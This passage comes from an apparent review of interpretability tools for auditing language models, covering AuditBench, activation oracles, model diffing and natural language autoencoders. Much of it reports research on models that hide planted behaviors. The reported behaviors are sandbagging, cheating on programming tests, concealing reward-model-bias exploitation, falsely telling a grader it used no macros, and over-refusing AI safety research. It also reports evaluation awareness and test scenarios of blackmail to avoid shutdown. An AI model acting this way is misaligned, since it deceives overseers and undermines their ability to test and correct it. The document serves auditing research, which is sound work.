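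That lead comes mostly from models trained on documents, the same kind of raw text that the tool has them continue. On the models trained with demonstrations and KTO, which were the hardest to audit, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve made the agent worse. AuditBench therefore shows black-box tools ahead, but mainly on models that might not resemble a real case of deception.

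The researchers had also refined their tools on 12 of the 56 models, none of them trained with KTO. This is a sensible way to save computing time, but it may partly explain why tools that helped on some of the easier models did not help on the harder ones.

### The anti-regulation model

One of the 14 behaviors is a bias against regulating AI, which appears when the model discusses specific legislation. In the version trained on documents and rewritten replies, the agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with SAE features. Those features included AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems, so the agent began asking about AI policy. The model's answers then showed that it was skeptical of AI regulation in particular.

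The features gave the agent a subject to ask about but not the answer, which it found through ordinary questions. If the features had been irrelevant, the agent would have wasted only a few questions.

Other tools worked better here. The agent succeeded 14 times with activation oracles and 15 times with either prefilling or text completion, each used with a helper model. The difference between 14 and 15 is too small to mean anything, but an auditor with either black-box tool would have had little need for the model's internals. The researchers had also refined their tools on this model, among others, so these results may overstate how well all of the tools work.

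None of the white-box tools helped with the model that treats Anthropic's researchers differently. When a helper model had the target write the users' messages, the target produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another. The SAE, the logit lens and the oracle all used activations from 50 generic questions, which may not have triggered a behavior that depends on who is asking.

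### From evidence to a correct answer

In AuditBench, tools that revealed useful evidence often did not improve the agent's results. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and find three causes.

Agents often don't use good tools, or use them badly. In two thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, the agent never tried it. When it could choose the first words of the target's reply, it often chose words the target would probably have produced anyway. Helper models improved results so much because they did this work for the agent.

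A noisy tool can also distract an agent from methods that were working. One tool gave the agent transcripts from Petri, an automated system that tests models in a wide range of scenarios. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and half of those with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the hidden behavior. Steering for honesty caused a similar problem, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the agents investigated those.

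Agents may not reach the right hypothesis even with good evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected answers to the test cases. An SAE feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems was closely related to this behavior, but agents that saw it asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Agents made a similar mistake with black-box evidence when they read a plain description of a model growing ever more enthusiastic and concluded that it was sycophantic.

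Claude Haiku 4.5's limits probably account for some of this. A more capable investigator might recognize what a feature for programming formats implies, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect better agents to depend less on helper models. But a better investigator would also ask better questions in an ordinary chat, so it is unclear which kind of tool would benefit more. The human blue team in the sandbagging game had a similar problem when it did not act on a correct signal from its probes.

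AuditBench gave each agent at most one extra tool, while real auditors could combine them, using features to choose a topic and text completion to explore it. Agents also had ten guesses per run, which made success easier. Because all 56 models have a planted behavior, an agent is never penalized for assuming that a model has one, and the benchmark does not measure the false alarms that caused the blue team to fail.

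### Activation oracles

SAE features come as long lists that someone has to interpret. An activation oracle is meant to avoid this by answering questions in plain language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one by further training a copy of the model under study. They record activations from that model and add them to the copy's own activations at placeholder tokens:

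h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here v is the recorded activation and h is the copy's activation at the placeholder. This is ordinary steering, with the added vector scaled to the same length as h. A written question follows, such as "Is this statement true?", and the copy learns to answer it.

The oracle was trained on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the standing instructions that the model was following, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting the words just before or after the recorded activations. None of the activations come from models with planted behaviors, but the oracle can be useful on such models without more training.

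The oracle did best on tests where models kept secrets. In one test, 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier white-box method. In another, where models secretly followed coded instructions, the oracle scored 59% against 52%. It matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three secret-keeping tests. But Karvonen and colleagues observed that it often guesses wrong and, because it never learned to express uncertainty, answers even when it has little evidence.

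*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) reports disappointing results from testing oracles on an ordinary reasoning model. Nearly half of the answers were too vague to be proved wrong. Others were made up. For example, when asked what alternatives the model was considering in a problem about arranging plates, the oracle answered with the letters of the word "BANANA".

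Correct answers were hard to interpret too, because an oracle trained to predict neighboring words may just be reconstructing the text, which doesn't help anyone who can already read it. To check for this, the researchers gave a model puzzles that were either complete or missing a necessary fact. They copied words from its reasoning about a complete puzzle into its reasoning about the incomplete version, and took activations from those words in both places. The words matched, but the model's internal state should have differed, since in one case it lacked a fact it needed. In 53 of 54 pairs, the oracle gave the same verdict for both versions on whether information was missing.

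Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reply that some of the negative results come from how people scored the oracles. The oracles tend to answer "no" to everything, so on a test for sycophancy the original oracle was right only 50% of the time. But it usually gave "yes" a higher probability in the sycophantic cases. Its AUC, the chance that a random sycophantic case scores higher than a random non-sycophantic one, was 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing. This answers only part of the criticism, because Jakkli and colleagues had already used AUC in their own sycophancy test and found at best 0.60.

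Better training data and activations from several layers improved the oracles, but the gain in capability was marginal and they still often give made-up answers. An easy remedy is to ask the same question several times. On the secret-word test, Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers and kept only those on which at least eight agreed. This raised the share of correct answers from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left an answer for only about a fifth of the cases. That could be enough for an auditor looking for leads, but not for someone who wants assurance that a model has no secret.

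### Are planted flaws like real ones?

All of these experiments use model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a known flaw. The results matter for safety only if finding a planted flaw is similar to finding one that arose by accident in training.

Planted flaws may be too easy to find. Comparisons of models before and after training have shown that training on one narrow behavior leaves traces in a model's activations, which more varied training might not. Oracles may benefit especially from these traces. Jakkli and colleagues steered a model very weakly toward talking like a pirate, and the oracle detected the change before it showed in the text. If planting a behavior adds a similar constant push to the activations, then success on model organisms is weak evidence of success on flaws that don't add one.

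Oracles normally learn from a clean model and then examine a flawed version of it. Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues instead trained one oracle on a small model that already favored Italian food excessively, and another on a model that focused excessively on submarines. Each oracle found the other model's quirk about as well as an ordinary oracle did, but rarely found the quirk it had been trained with. Oracles trained on the secret-word models failed in a similar way.

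The researchers suggest that an oracle learns to ignore whatever is always present. If a fondness for Italian food affects every activation in the training data but none of the correct answers mention it, reporting it only makes the oracle's answers worse. This is a serious problem for diagnosing natural flaws, because some arise during pretraining and there may be no clean version of the model from which an oracle could learn. However, the experiment tested the worst case, using small models that already showed the quirk in full.

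Planted flaws may also be harder to find than flaws a model develops by itself. Taylor and colleagues point out that the red team trained Cedar directly to underperform, so it never had to work out in writing when or how to do so. A model that developed sandbagging by itself might have to reason about it, and auditors could read that reasoning. Cedar may also have had no real representation of itself as deceiving anyone, which would leave less for a deception probe to detect.

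Wang, Bau and Wallace show in *How to Train Your Model Organism* (October 2026) that the way researchers build these models affects what auditors find. They argue that a good model organism should have the intended flaw but otherwise perform, write and reason much like the model it came from. They examined 80 published models that follow hidden rules, for instance about whether to buy a car, and found that planting the rule had also damaged the models' conversation and made their written reasoning easy to tell from the original's. They then planted the same rules by a gentler method, training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the more the logit lens tended to help an auditor find its rule.

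So a badly made model organism can make an interpretability tool look worse than it is, which is the opposite of the usual worry. But the direction was not consistent across the 163 models built and audited for the paper, which gave biased answers to medical questions. Among models biased by race, a white-box tool related to the logit lens revealed more about the bias in those that had kept more of their medical knowledge. Among models biased by gender, the tool revealed less in those that had kept more of their ability to chat. These are correlations, and they don't show that preserving a model's abilities makes its flaw easier or harder to see.

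In the medical audits, as in AuditBench, access to internals helped most where the audit was already easiest. Auditors found racial bias most often and age bias least often. All three white-box tools helped them find racial bias, while steering for honesty made them worse at finding age bias. The case for interpretability as a diagnostic tool depends on it helping most in the hard audits, because auditors most need internals when a model's outputs reveal little. However, both studies used small or inexpensive models as investigators, and neither tested a stronger one across its full set of targets.

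## What does comparing a model before and after training reveal?

A developer auditing its own model usually has a copy from before the latest round of training. Comparing the two versions, which researchers call model diffing, narrows the search to what changed. Turning a model that predicts text into a chatbot takes far less computation than the original training, so Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, expect the changes to be limited and easier to understand than a whole model. The auditor also has less need to guess what to look for. Ordinary evaluations detect only what their designers had in mind, as Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*.

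Comparing a model before and after training shows only what changed, so it can't reveal a flaw that was there before that training and remains afterward. Developers also intend most of the changes that training makes, such as a chatbot learning to refuse dangerous requests, so someone still has to decide which differences are faults.

### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that covers two models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), a team at Anthropic, introduced it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. Researchers run both models on the same text and record their activations. The crosscoder converts each pair of activations into a single list of feature strengths z, nearly all of them zero. It then rebuilds both models' activations from that list, using a separate set of directions for each model:

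h_before ≈ z₁b₁ + z₂b₂ + … + zₘbₘ

h_after ≈ z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Training minimizes the squared errors of both reconstructions plus a penalty, λ times the sum of every z(‖a‖ + ‖b‖), where λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. If both models use a feature, both of its directions need some length. If only the later model uses it, b can shrink to nothing. Researchers therefore sort the features by comparing the two lengths:

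r = ½ (1 + (‖a‖ − ‖b‖) / max(‖a‖, ‖b‖))

A feature with r = 1 belongs only to the later model, one with r = 0 only to the earlier model, and one with r = 0.5 equally to both. Minder and Dumas's team counts any feature with r above 0.9 as exclusive to the later model. A feature whose length is 0.1 before training and 1 after has r = 0.95, so it qualifies.

Lindsey and colleagues described their comparisons of models as "very preliminary" and did not understand many of the features they found. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a later paper by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that features exclusive to one model tend to be active on many inputs and to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. This is a problem for auditors because the exclusive features are the ones they want to interpret.

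A crosscoder can also compare models that were trained separately from the start. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes one trained on 100 million pairs of activations from a Llama model and a Qwen model, which come from different companies. Such a comparison could in principle expose a flaw that one model has had since its original training, but it also includes every other difference between the two.

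### Differences that the method creates

Many of the features that a crosscoder assigns to only one model are present in both. Minder and colleagues attribute this error to the crosscoder's sparsity penalty, which can cause it in two ways.

The penalty can erase a weak direction. Suppose a concept has strength z = 1, its direction has length 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the earlier model, and λ is 0.5. For a direction whose true length is t, training chooses the length m that minimizes

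(t − m)² + 0.5m

The answer is m = t − 0.25, or zero when that would be negative. This gives 0.75 for the chat model's direction and 0 for the earlier model's, so r = 1. The concept looks new, although the earlier model already had it at a fifth of the strength.

The penalty can also split a shared concept in two. A single feature with directions in both models has a penalty of z(‖a‖ + ‖b‖). Two features that are active at the same times, one for each model, have a combined penalty of z‖a‖ + z‖b‖, which is the same amount. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the single shared feature, and a split concept looks like one concept lost and another gained. The researchers found such pairs with identical directions.

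To detect false differences, researchers take a feature that supposedly belongs only to the chat model and calculate how much of it best accounts for the earlier model's activations, then divide that by the amount that best accounts for the chat model's. A ratio near zero means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one means both models have it to the same degree. Researchers can also calculate the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it missed. An erased concept appears in the missed part, and a split concept appears in the reconstructed part.

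A different training rule prevents most of the errors. A BatchTopK crosscoder keeps a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch of text and sets the rest to zero, with no penalty on length, so splitting a concept takes up two of those places instead of one. On the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, most of the 3,176 features that the original crosscoder labeled as exclusive to the chat model failed the ratio test, while most of those from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed.

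Passing the test shows that a feature is specific to the chat model, but not that it affects behavior. To check for an effect, Minder and colleagues added selected features to the earlier model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how close the predictions came to the chat model's own. They ranked the new crosscoder's 3,176 most exclusive features by r. Adding the top half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions for the opening words of a reply, while adding the bottom half closed 6%. In the original crosscoder, ranking by r did not identify the features that affected predictions.

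Some of the surviving features are quite specific. One responds strongly to "When were you scared?" and much less to "When are people scared?", so it seems to detect questions about the model itself. Another responds when a user states something false. Several concern refusal but have different triggers. One of these is active when a user says he dislikes French people but not when he asks how to build a bomb.

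The new crosscoder still misses a lot. Over full replies, all its features together closed 59% of the gap, but the part of the chat model's activations that it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. It also cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses in new situations. So an auditor who reads every exclusive feature and finds nothing wrong has examined only part of what changed.

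### Averaging the difference

A simpler method needs no dictionary. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (October 2025) describe it in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They run both models on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text that have nothing to do with the training under investigation. At a middle layer, for each of the first five tokens, they compute

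δ = average of (h_after − h_before)

Differences that depend on a particular text tend to average out, which leaves any shift that training adds to everything.

The researchers translate δ into words with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts δ into a prompt that sets up a pattern of repeating words and records which words the model predicts next. They also use δ as a steering vector on unrelated chat requests, which exaggerates whatever training added. One of their models had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. Its δ translated into words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and when they steered the model with δ and asked for a joke about a barista, its response included a "cozy cat coffee".

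They tested the method on 33 model organisms made from seven models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents. Six had been trained on bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, which can make a model misbehave much more widely, an effect called emergent misalignment. Six had been trained to give hints about a word without revealing it, and one was the cat-loving model. An agent running on GPT-5 tried to work out what each model had been trained on. In each interaction, the agent could send one prompt to both versions of the model. Another model graded the agent's answer from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant that the agent had found the broad topic, and higher grades required details.

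| What the agent had | Share of models with grade 2 or higher | Share with grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 interactions | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences and no interactions | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only, with 50 interactions | 39% | 1% |

This is a much larger advantage for a white-box tool than any in AuditBench. But the competing agents could only chat with the models. They did not have text completion, which was the strongest tool in AuditBench and should suit the 20 of these 33 models that had learned from documents. The table therefore shows only that the differences are more useful than simple prompting, which is a weak baseline. The secret-word models were an exception because they talked openly about their guessing game, so chat was enough.

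### Why the traces are so easy to read

The researchers suspect their method works so well because the models were trained on such narrow data. If every training document is about baking cakes, a model can reduce its error by favoring that topic whatever text it is given.

They tested this by removing the lean. While the trained model ran, they replaced the part of its activations along δ with the corresponding part from the earlier model. All three models became worse at predicting the training documents. A Qwen and a Llama model became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the lean is a form of overfitting. The result for the third, a Gemma model, was unclear because replacing its activations along almost any direction made its predictions worse.

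Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces. Adding one ordinary document for every ten about the false facts weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts of each, the agents' average grade never rose above 2. Some models also learned the false facts less well from the mixture, so the traces may have faded partly because there was less to detect. When the researchers applied the method to ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, they found little or no trace.

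Given these results, a developer can't infer much from the 91% about whether comparison would reveal a fault that arose during months of varied training. The method could still be a good way to check a model trained on one narrow subject, perhaps a customized model from an outside supplier. *Narrow Finetuning* (2025) advises researchers who build model organisms to mix in as much unrelated data as they can without losing the behavior they want to plant.

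### Crosscoders for small changes

The averaging method easily detects the effects of narrow training, but they are hard to detect with a crosscoder. A crosscoder is trained to reconstruct activations, and a small change in behavior adds little to the total error. Only a limited number of features can be active at once, so they go to concepts that both models use constantly. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (May 2026) raises the same concern about finding backdoors, where the change between the models is what an auditor wants to see.

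Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (March 2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add the change itself to the training objective. Their extra term is

‖(h_after − h_before) − Σ zⱼ(aⱼ − bⱼ)‖²

The sum leaves out a fifth of the dictionary, which they set aside for shared concepts, so the remaining features have to account for the difference. They also amplify the difference by collecting 200,000 general prompts, having each model answer half, and running both models on the resulting conversations.

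They tried this on ten model organisms of the same four kinds. For each, they steered with the three features that belonged most clearly to the trained model. A method succeeded if steering with a feature changed the planted behavior and the texts that activated that feature most strongly made sense. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten, an older design that also sets aside shared features on six, and BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five.

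To check whether the method reports differences that don't exist, the researchers compared a Llama model with an identical copy of itself. On a scale where 0.5 means that both models use a feature equally, every feature outside the shared part fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method correctly reported no difference. Their claim of zero false positives is less informative than it sounds, because they count a false positive whenever a method finds nothing useful in a model, which most people would call a miss. In most of the ten models, only the top feature of the three affected behavior, so a developer would have to test each candidate before trusting it.

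A language model graded how well each method's results revealed the training topic. Delta-Crosscoder did about as well as the averaging method on three of the four kinds of model and worse on the cat lover, so the dictionary is not needed to learn the topic. The dictionary's advantage is separating changes that happened together. In the models trained on bad advice, it found one feature that controlled harmful answers and another that controlled refusals.

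### How much depends on the internals?

Comparison does not require access to the internals at all. Diff Mining, which Kocher, West and colleagues (August 2026) introduce in *Diff Mining*, compares the models' logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. For each token v in a given context, it computes

Δ = (logit of v after training) − (logit of v before training)

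The researchers suggest running the method on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web pages. At each of those 30,000 positions, they record the 100 tokens whose logits rose the most. They then count how often each token appears in these lists and show the auditor the 100 most frequent. Because the method covers every token's score, it can detect a rise in the score of a word that is still too improbable for the model to write.

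Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the averaging method on models whose training data contained different amounts of ordinary text, from none to twice as much as the planted material. Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant words at every ratio, and agents that were given its words earned higher grades. Diluting the planted material with ordinary text made the averaging method fail, so Diff Mining is a significant improvement in the more realistic cases.

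They also tried Diff Mining on an open copy of the model from Marks and colleagues' auditing game. That model had learned 52 invented claims about what reward models prefer, and was then trained to hide them. Diff Mining listed words related to at least a third of the claims, including "Kotlin", a programming language that appears in a claim about code, and "chocolate", from a claim that reward models like chocolate in any recipe. The words it listed depended on the text used. Spanish or multilingual text brought up words for colors, which match a claim about Spanish replies.

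The researchers had the full list of claims when they matched words to claims, which made the test easier. Some of the matched words, such as "math" and "Tech", are so general that they could have matched by chance. An auditor who saw "Kotlin" would know to investigate that topic but not what the model had learned about it. The researchers recommend the method only as a first pass in an audit.

Still, the direct comparison between the two methods qualifies the results for activation differences, because having the earlier model helped a great deal but reading its internals was less useful than reading its output scores. Developers have access to both the internals and the scores, while outside auditors often have neither because many commercial services return only text.

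Kempf and colleagues compared two methods of finding systematic differences between two models from text alone, using the models' answers to 1,000 real user requests. In the simple method, a language model lists how each pair of answers differs, a program groups similar remarks, and the language model summarizes each group. The other method passes all the answers through a separate "reader" model that has an SAE, and looks for features that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's.

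The two approaches produced claims that were about equally accurate on 500 new requests. Both detected the harmful advice from a model trained to give risky financial advice, but only the simple approach detected that the model's average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. The SAE's descriptions were often too literal. When a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began using more tables, the simple approach identified the tables, while the SAE described vertical bars and hyphens. The researchers confirmed by counting that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

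The SAE analyzed only the text of the models under comparison, not their internals, so this result does not show that white-box diagnosis failed. It does show a limit of methods that use only text. Both approaches failed on a model trained to assume that its user is a woman, because that assumption never appeared in its answers to these requests. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the internals could plausibly have revealed it, but they did not test this.

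### What developers can do with a difference

A developer who finds a difference can look for its source in the training data, write a test for it, or suppress the feature behind it. The studies tried these approaches to very different degrees.

These studies give good reason to think that a difference between the models could lead researchers to the training data behind it. Steering with δ produced text that resembled the training documents. In the cat-loving model, the texts that most strongly activated Delta-Crosscoder's feature contained number patterns like those in its training data. But the researchers already had the data and used it to confirm their findings. None of them started from a difference, found the examples responsible, removed them and trained again. In the experiments with mixed data, researchers did change the training set, but they did so to hide the traces while keeping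 the models' false beliefs.

Testing is the best-supported use. The GPT-5 agents turned words such as "cake" into questions and asked both versions of the model. With five interactions, the share of models whose topic the agents found rose from 82% to 91%. Kempf and colleagues checked every claimed difference on new requests. A developer could run a simple test, such as the count of tables, on every later version.

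Kassem and colleagues tried to suppress the behaviors by steering against the features they found. When asked for its favorite animal, the cat-loving model then said it had none and didn't mention cats. In the models trained on bad advice, steering against the harmful feature reduced misbehavior, but this effect was smaller than the increase caused by steering toward the feature in the original, well-behaved model. Earlier work on the persona features behind emergent misalignment also found that such features exist before the harmful training but become reliably active only afterward, which may be why the original model was so easy to steer toward misbehavior.

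The refusal feature shows how a developer could suppress the wrong feature. It was among the clearest differences in these models, so it would be near the top of any list of candidates. The models refused harmless requests when steered toward it and answered requests for help with violence and building weapons when steered against it.

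## What has interpretability found in models prepared for release?

Finding a fault in a model prepared for release is better evidence for interpretability than winning an auditing game, because nobody planted the fault. But there is no list of the model's faults to check against, so an audit that finds nothing may have missed them. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which reports white-box findings in its system cards, the documents on safety and capability tests that it publishes with new models. Anthropic makes the models and the tools, so it has a stake in how well they perform, although some of the results below are unflattering to both.

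### Turning activations into text

One of Anthropic's newest auditing tools is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in ordinary sentences. To build one, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model to work as a pair. The activation verbalizer receives an activation h from the model under study and writes a short text z about it. The activation reconstructor receives only the text and tries to reproduce the activation. The pair's error is

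L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstruction. If the text leaves out something important about h, the reconstructor has no other way to recover it, so a lower error should mean a more informative text. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs in the paper score between 0.6 and 0.8.

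The researchers can train the reconstructor directly to reduce the error because it outputs numbers. The verbalizer outputs words, so they train it with reinforcement learning, giving it a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer. Neither copy works at first, because a language model has never been given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore start by having Claude Opus 4.5 read many pieces of text and write down what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. Training both copies on these summaries gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning then raises further.

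An auditor using an activation oracle has to think of a question, and the question may suggest an answer. An NLA needs no question, which makes it more useful to someone who has only a vague idea of what is wrong.

The training objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two copies could have developed a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information.

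False details are a bigger problem. One explanation of a rhyme about a carrot quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Another, for a passage on Korean history, named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than specific ones. They also found that claims were more reliable when they recurred at neighboring tokens. More training did not reduce the rate of false claims.

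The claims an auditor cares about describe what the model computed internally. They are harder to check than claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it might infer something plausible that the model under study never computed. It might also fail to describe some things, such as the trigger of a backdoor.

NLAs also take a lot of computation to use. Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens, and the researchers consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Auditors therefore have to choose which tokens to examine.

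### The auditing game again

The researchers tested NLAs on a version of the model from Marks and colleagues' auditing game, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits supposed biases of reward models and conceals this. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 won if it established that the model knew about these biases as a documented phenomenon, but not if it only noticed the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes.

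Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs when they had an NLA. Without one, they succeeded in less than 3% of runs, even when they had other interpretability tools.

The researchers also had information that an auditor of an unfamiliar model would lack. Earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias at a particular layer, and they trained the NLA at that layer. The output of NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connected them.

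Searching the training data was a strong alternative to using the NLA. When agents could search only the text from the first stage of training, which included the invented documents about reward models, they often found those documents almost immediately, and the NLA gave no benefit. Agents with access to all the training data did worse because they mostly searched the later stages, and the NLA helped them. Developers have their own training data, so an NLA is most useful to them when they don't know what to search for.

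### The language fault in Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian, Spanish or Arabic. In one example, a distressed user wrote at 3 a.m. about drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian.

The model's activations suggested that the cue came before the mention of vodka. According to the system card in which Anthropic first reported the case, an SAE feature for Russia became active at the word "next", well before "vodka". At the word "sitting", a generated explanation described "a user message in broken English, likely translated from Russian". Anthropic calls the tool that wrote this an activation oracle in the card, but the tool produced free-form descriptions instead of answering questions, and the later paper presents the case as an example of NLAs. When the researchers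 changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

They then examined five conversations in which the model had switched languages, each time to a different one. In each conversation, the explanations mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before the reply began, and hardly mentioned any other foreign language. So the model seemed to be guessing the user's native language from very weak evidence.

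This suggested that someone might have translated foreign prompts in the training data into English but left the replies in the original language. Training on such data would have taught the model to look for signs of a "real" language behind the English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found training data like this.

Neither the paper nor the system card's discussion of the fault reports that anyone corrected the data, retrained without it, or compared how often the fault occurred before and after. The card says the fault occurred in "earlier versions", which suggests that it was gone or rare by release, but training changed many other things in the meantime. Anthropic's shorter summary states that this data caused the fault, but the paper's evidence is weaker than that. Finding the predicted data supports the explanation but doesn't show that removing the data would stop the behavior.

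The case is still the clearest published example of interpretability leading researchers from a symptom in a production model to its probable source. People noticed the symptom in ordinary outputs, researchers formed a hypothesis from the model's internals, and the training data supported it. A simpler method, flagging every training example whose prompt and reply were in different languages, should have found the same data if someone had thought to try it. The NLA helped mainly by making that search an obvious thing to try.

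Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a second fault that NLAs helped trace to training data. Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that the answer to a math problem was 24 but kept writing 48. The researchers already suspected that it had memorized wrong answers from its training, and they used NLAs to investigate.

### Telling a mistake from a lie

Diagnosis can also show that a fault is less sinister than it looks. In one test of Opus 4.6, Anthropic rigged a code tool to return 492 for a calculation whose answer was 491, but the model reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active in the transcript, so the researchers considered whether the model meant to deceive.

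The researchers traced the computation with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular output. The model had calculated 491 while reading the question, and this result influenced its answer more than the tool's result did. The features for deception became active only after the model had given its answer. The researchers concluded that the model hadn't planned to deceive, although it then represented its report as misleading. An auditor who had looked only at which features were active could easily have concluded that the deception was planned.

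In another case, Claude Mythos Preview was told during training to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. The NLA explanations described this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task. A careful reader could have caught the false statement from the code alone, so the NLA added evidence only about the motive, and its claims about motives are the hardest to verify.

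An experiment on Opus 4.6 by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offers some indirect support for such readings. The user asked for an odd number, but the standing instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's explanations of the model's activations, ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the outputs as a steering vector. This vector made the model give odd numbers more often than a random vector did. The result is good evidence that the explanation captured something that affected the answer, but the behavior was fragile, and the researchers apparently could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

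Anthropic does report before-and-after rates for one fault, refusing reasonable requests for help with AI safety research. Its Claude 4.5 models refused around 60% of a set of these requests, and Opus 4.6 refused 14%. The improvement can't be credited to interpretability, because the published analysis examined the refusals that remained in Opus 4.6. It found that features for harmful and deceptive requests were active while the model was still reading the prompt, which suggests that the model mistook the requests for dangerous ones.

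### Does the model recognize the test?

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in real use. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they suspect they are being tested. If a model can recognize a test without mentioning it, reading its reasoning will not be enough to detect this.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognized tests without saying so. They picked 50 random tokens from each transcript and generated an NLA explanation for each token. A transcript counted as showing awareness if another model judged that at least one explanation referred to a test.

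Anthropic tested whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files. It reports signs that the model was aware of being tested in 16% of cases, although the model never mentioned a test. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, and under 1% in real conversations from users who had allowed Anthropic to train on their data.

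Under the rule for counting awareness, the 16% and 26% figures depend on how many tokens the researchers sampled, so they do not mean that the model believed it was in a test that often. Suppose one explanation in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake. With 50 explanations for each transcript, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware even if the model never recognized a test. But the researchers applied the same rule to real conversations, so the difference between the settings is more informative than either figure.

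The researchers also tried to change the model's awareness to see whether the measurement changed too. Steering toward awareness raised the measurement on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic lowered the measurement or left it unchanged.

The measurement can also be too low. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, it mentioned its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. Fifty tokens are a small sample of a reply several thousand tokens long, and even explanations of tokens next to the written suspicion did not mention it. An auditor should therefore use NLAs in addition to reading what the model writes. The researchers did not test whether a linear probe, or simply asking the model afterward, would have worked as well.

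### Steering a model in order to test it

If a model recognizes when it is being tested, developers need to know whether this affects the results. The question became urgent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic called its most aligned model yet. Apollo Research, an outside organization that tested the model, could not rule out that its low rates of deception were partly due to its awareness of being tested (Fortune, 2025).

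Anthropic looked for an explanation inside the model by comparing versions from different points in training. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that features for "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during training. The same features became active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail.

The researchers then steered the model away from these representations while it took the tests. Sonnet 4.5 much less often mentioned that it was being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved more. The model had therefore looked somewhat safer in the ordinary tests than it did when the researchers suppressed its recognition of them.

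This intervention was diagnostic because its purpose was to learn how the unchanged model might behave when it did not recognize a test. The result could still have been informative if steering had made the model useless for ordinary work, but a repair with that side effect would have failed.

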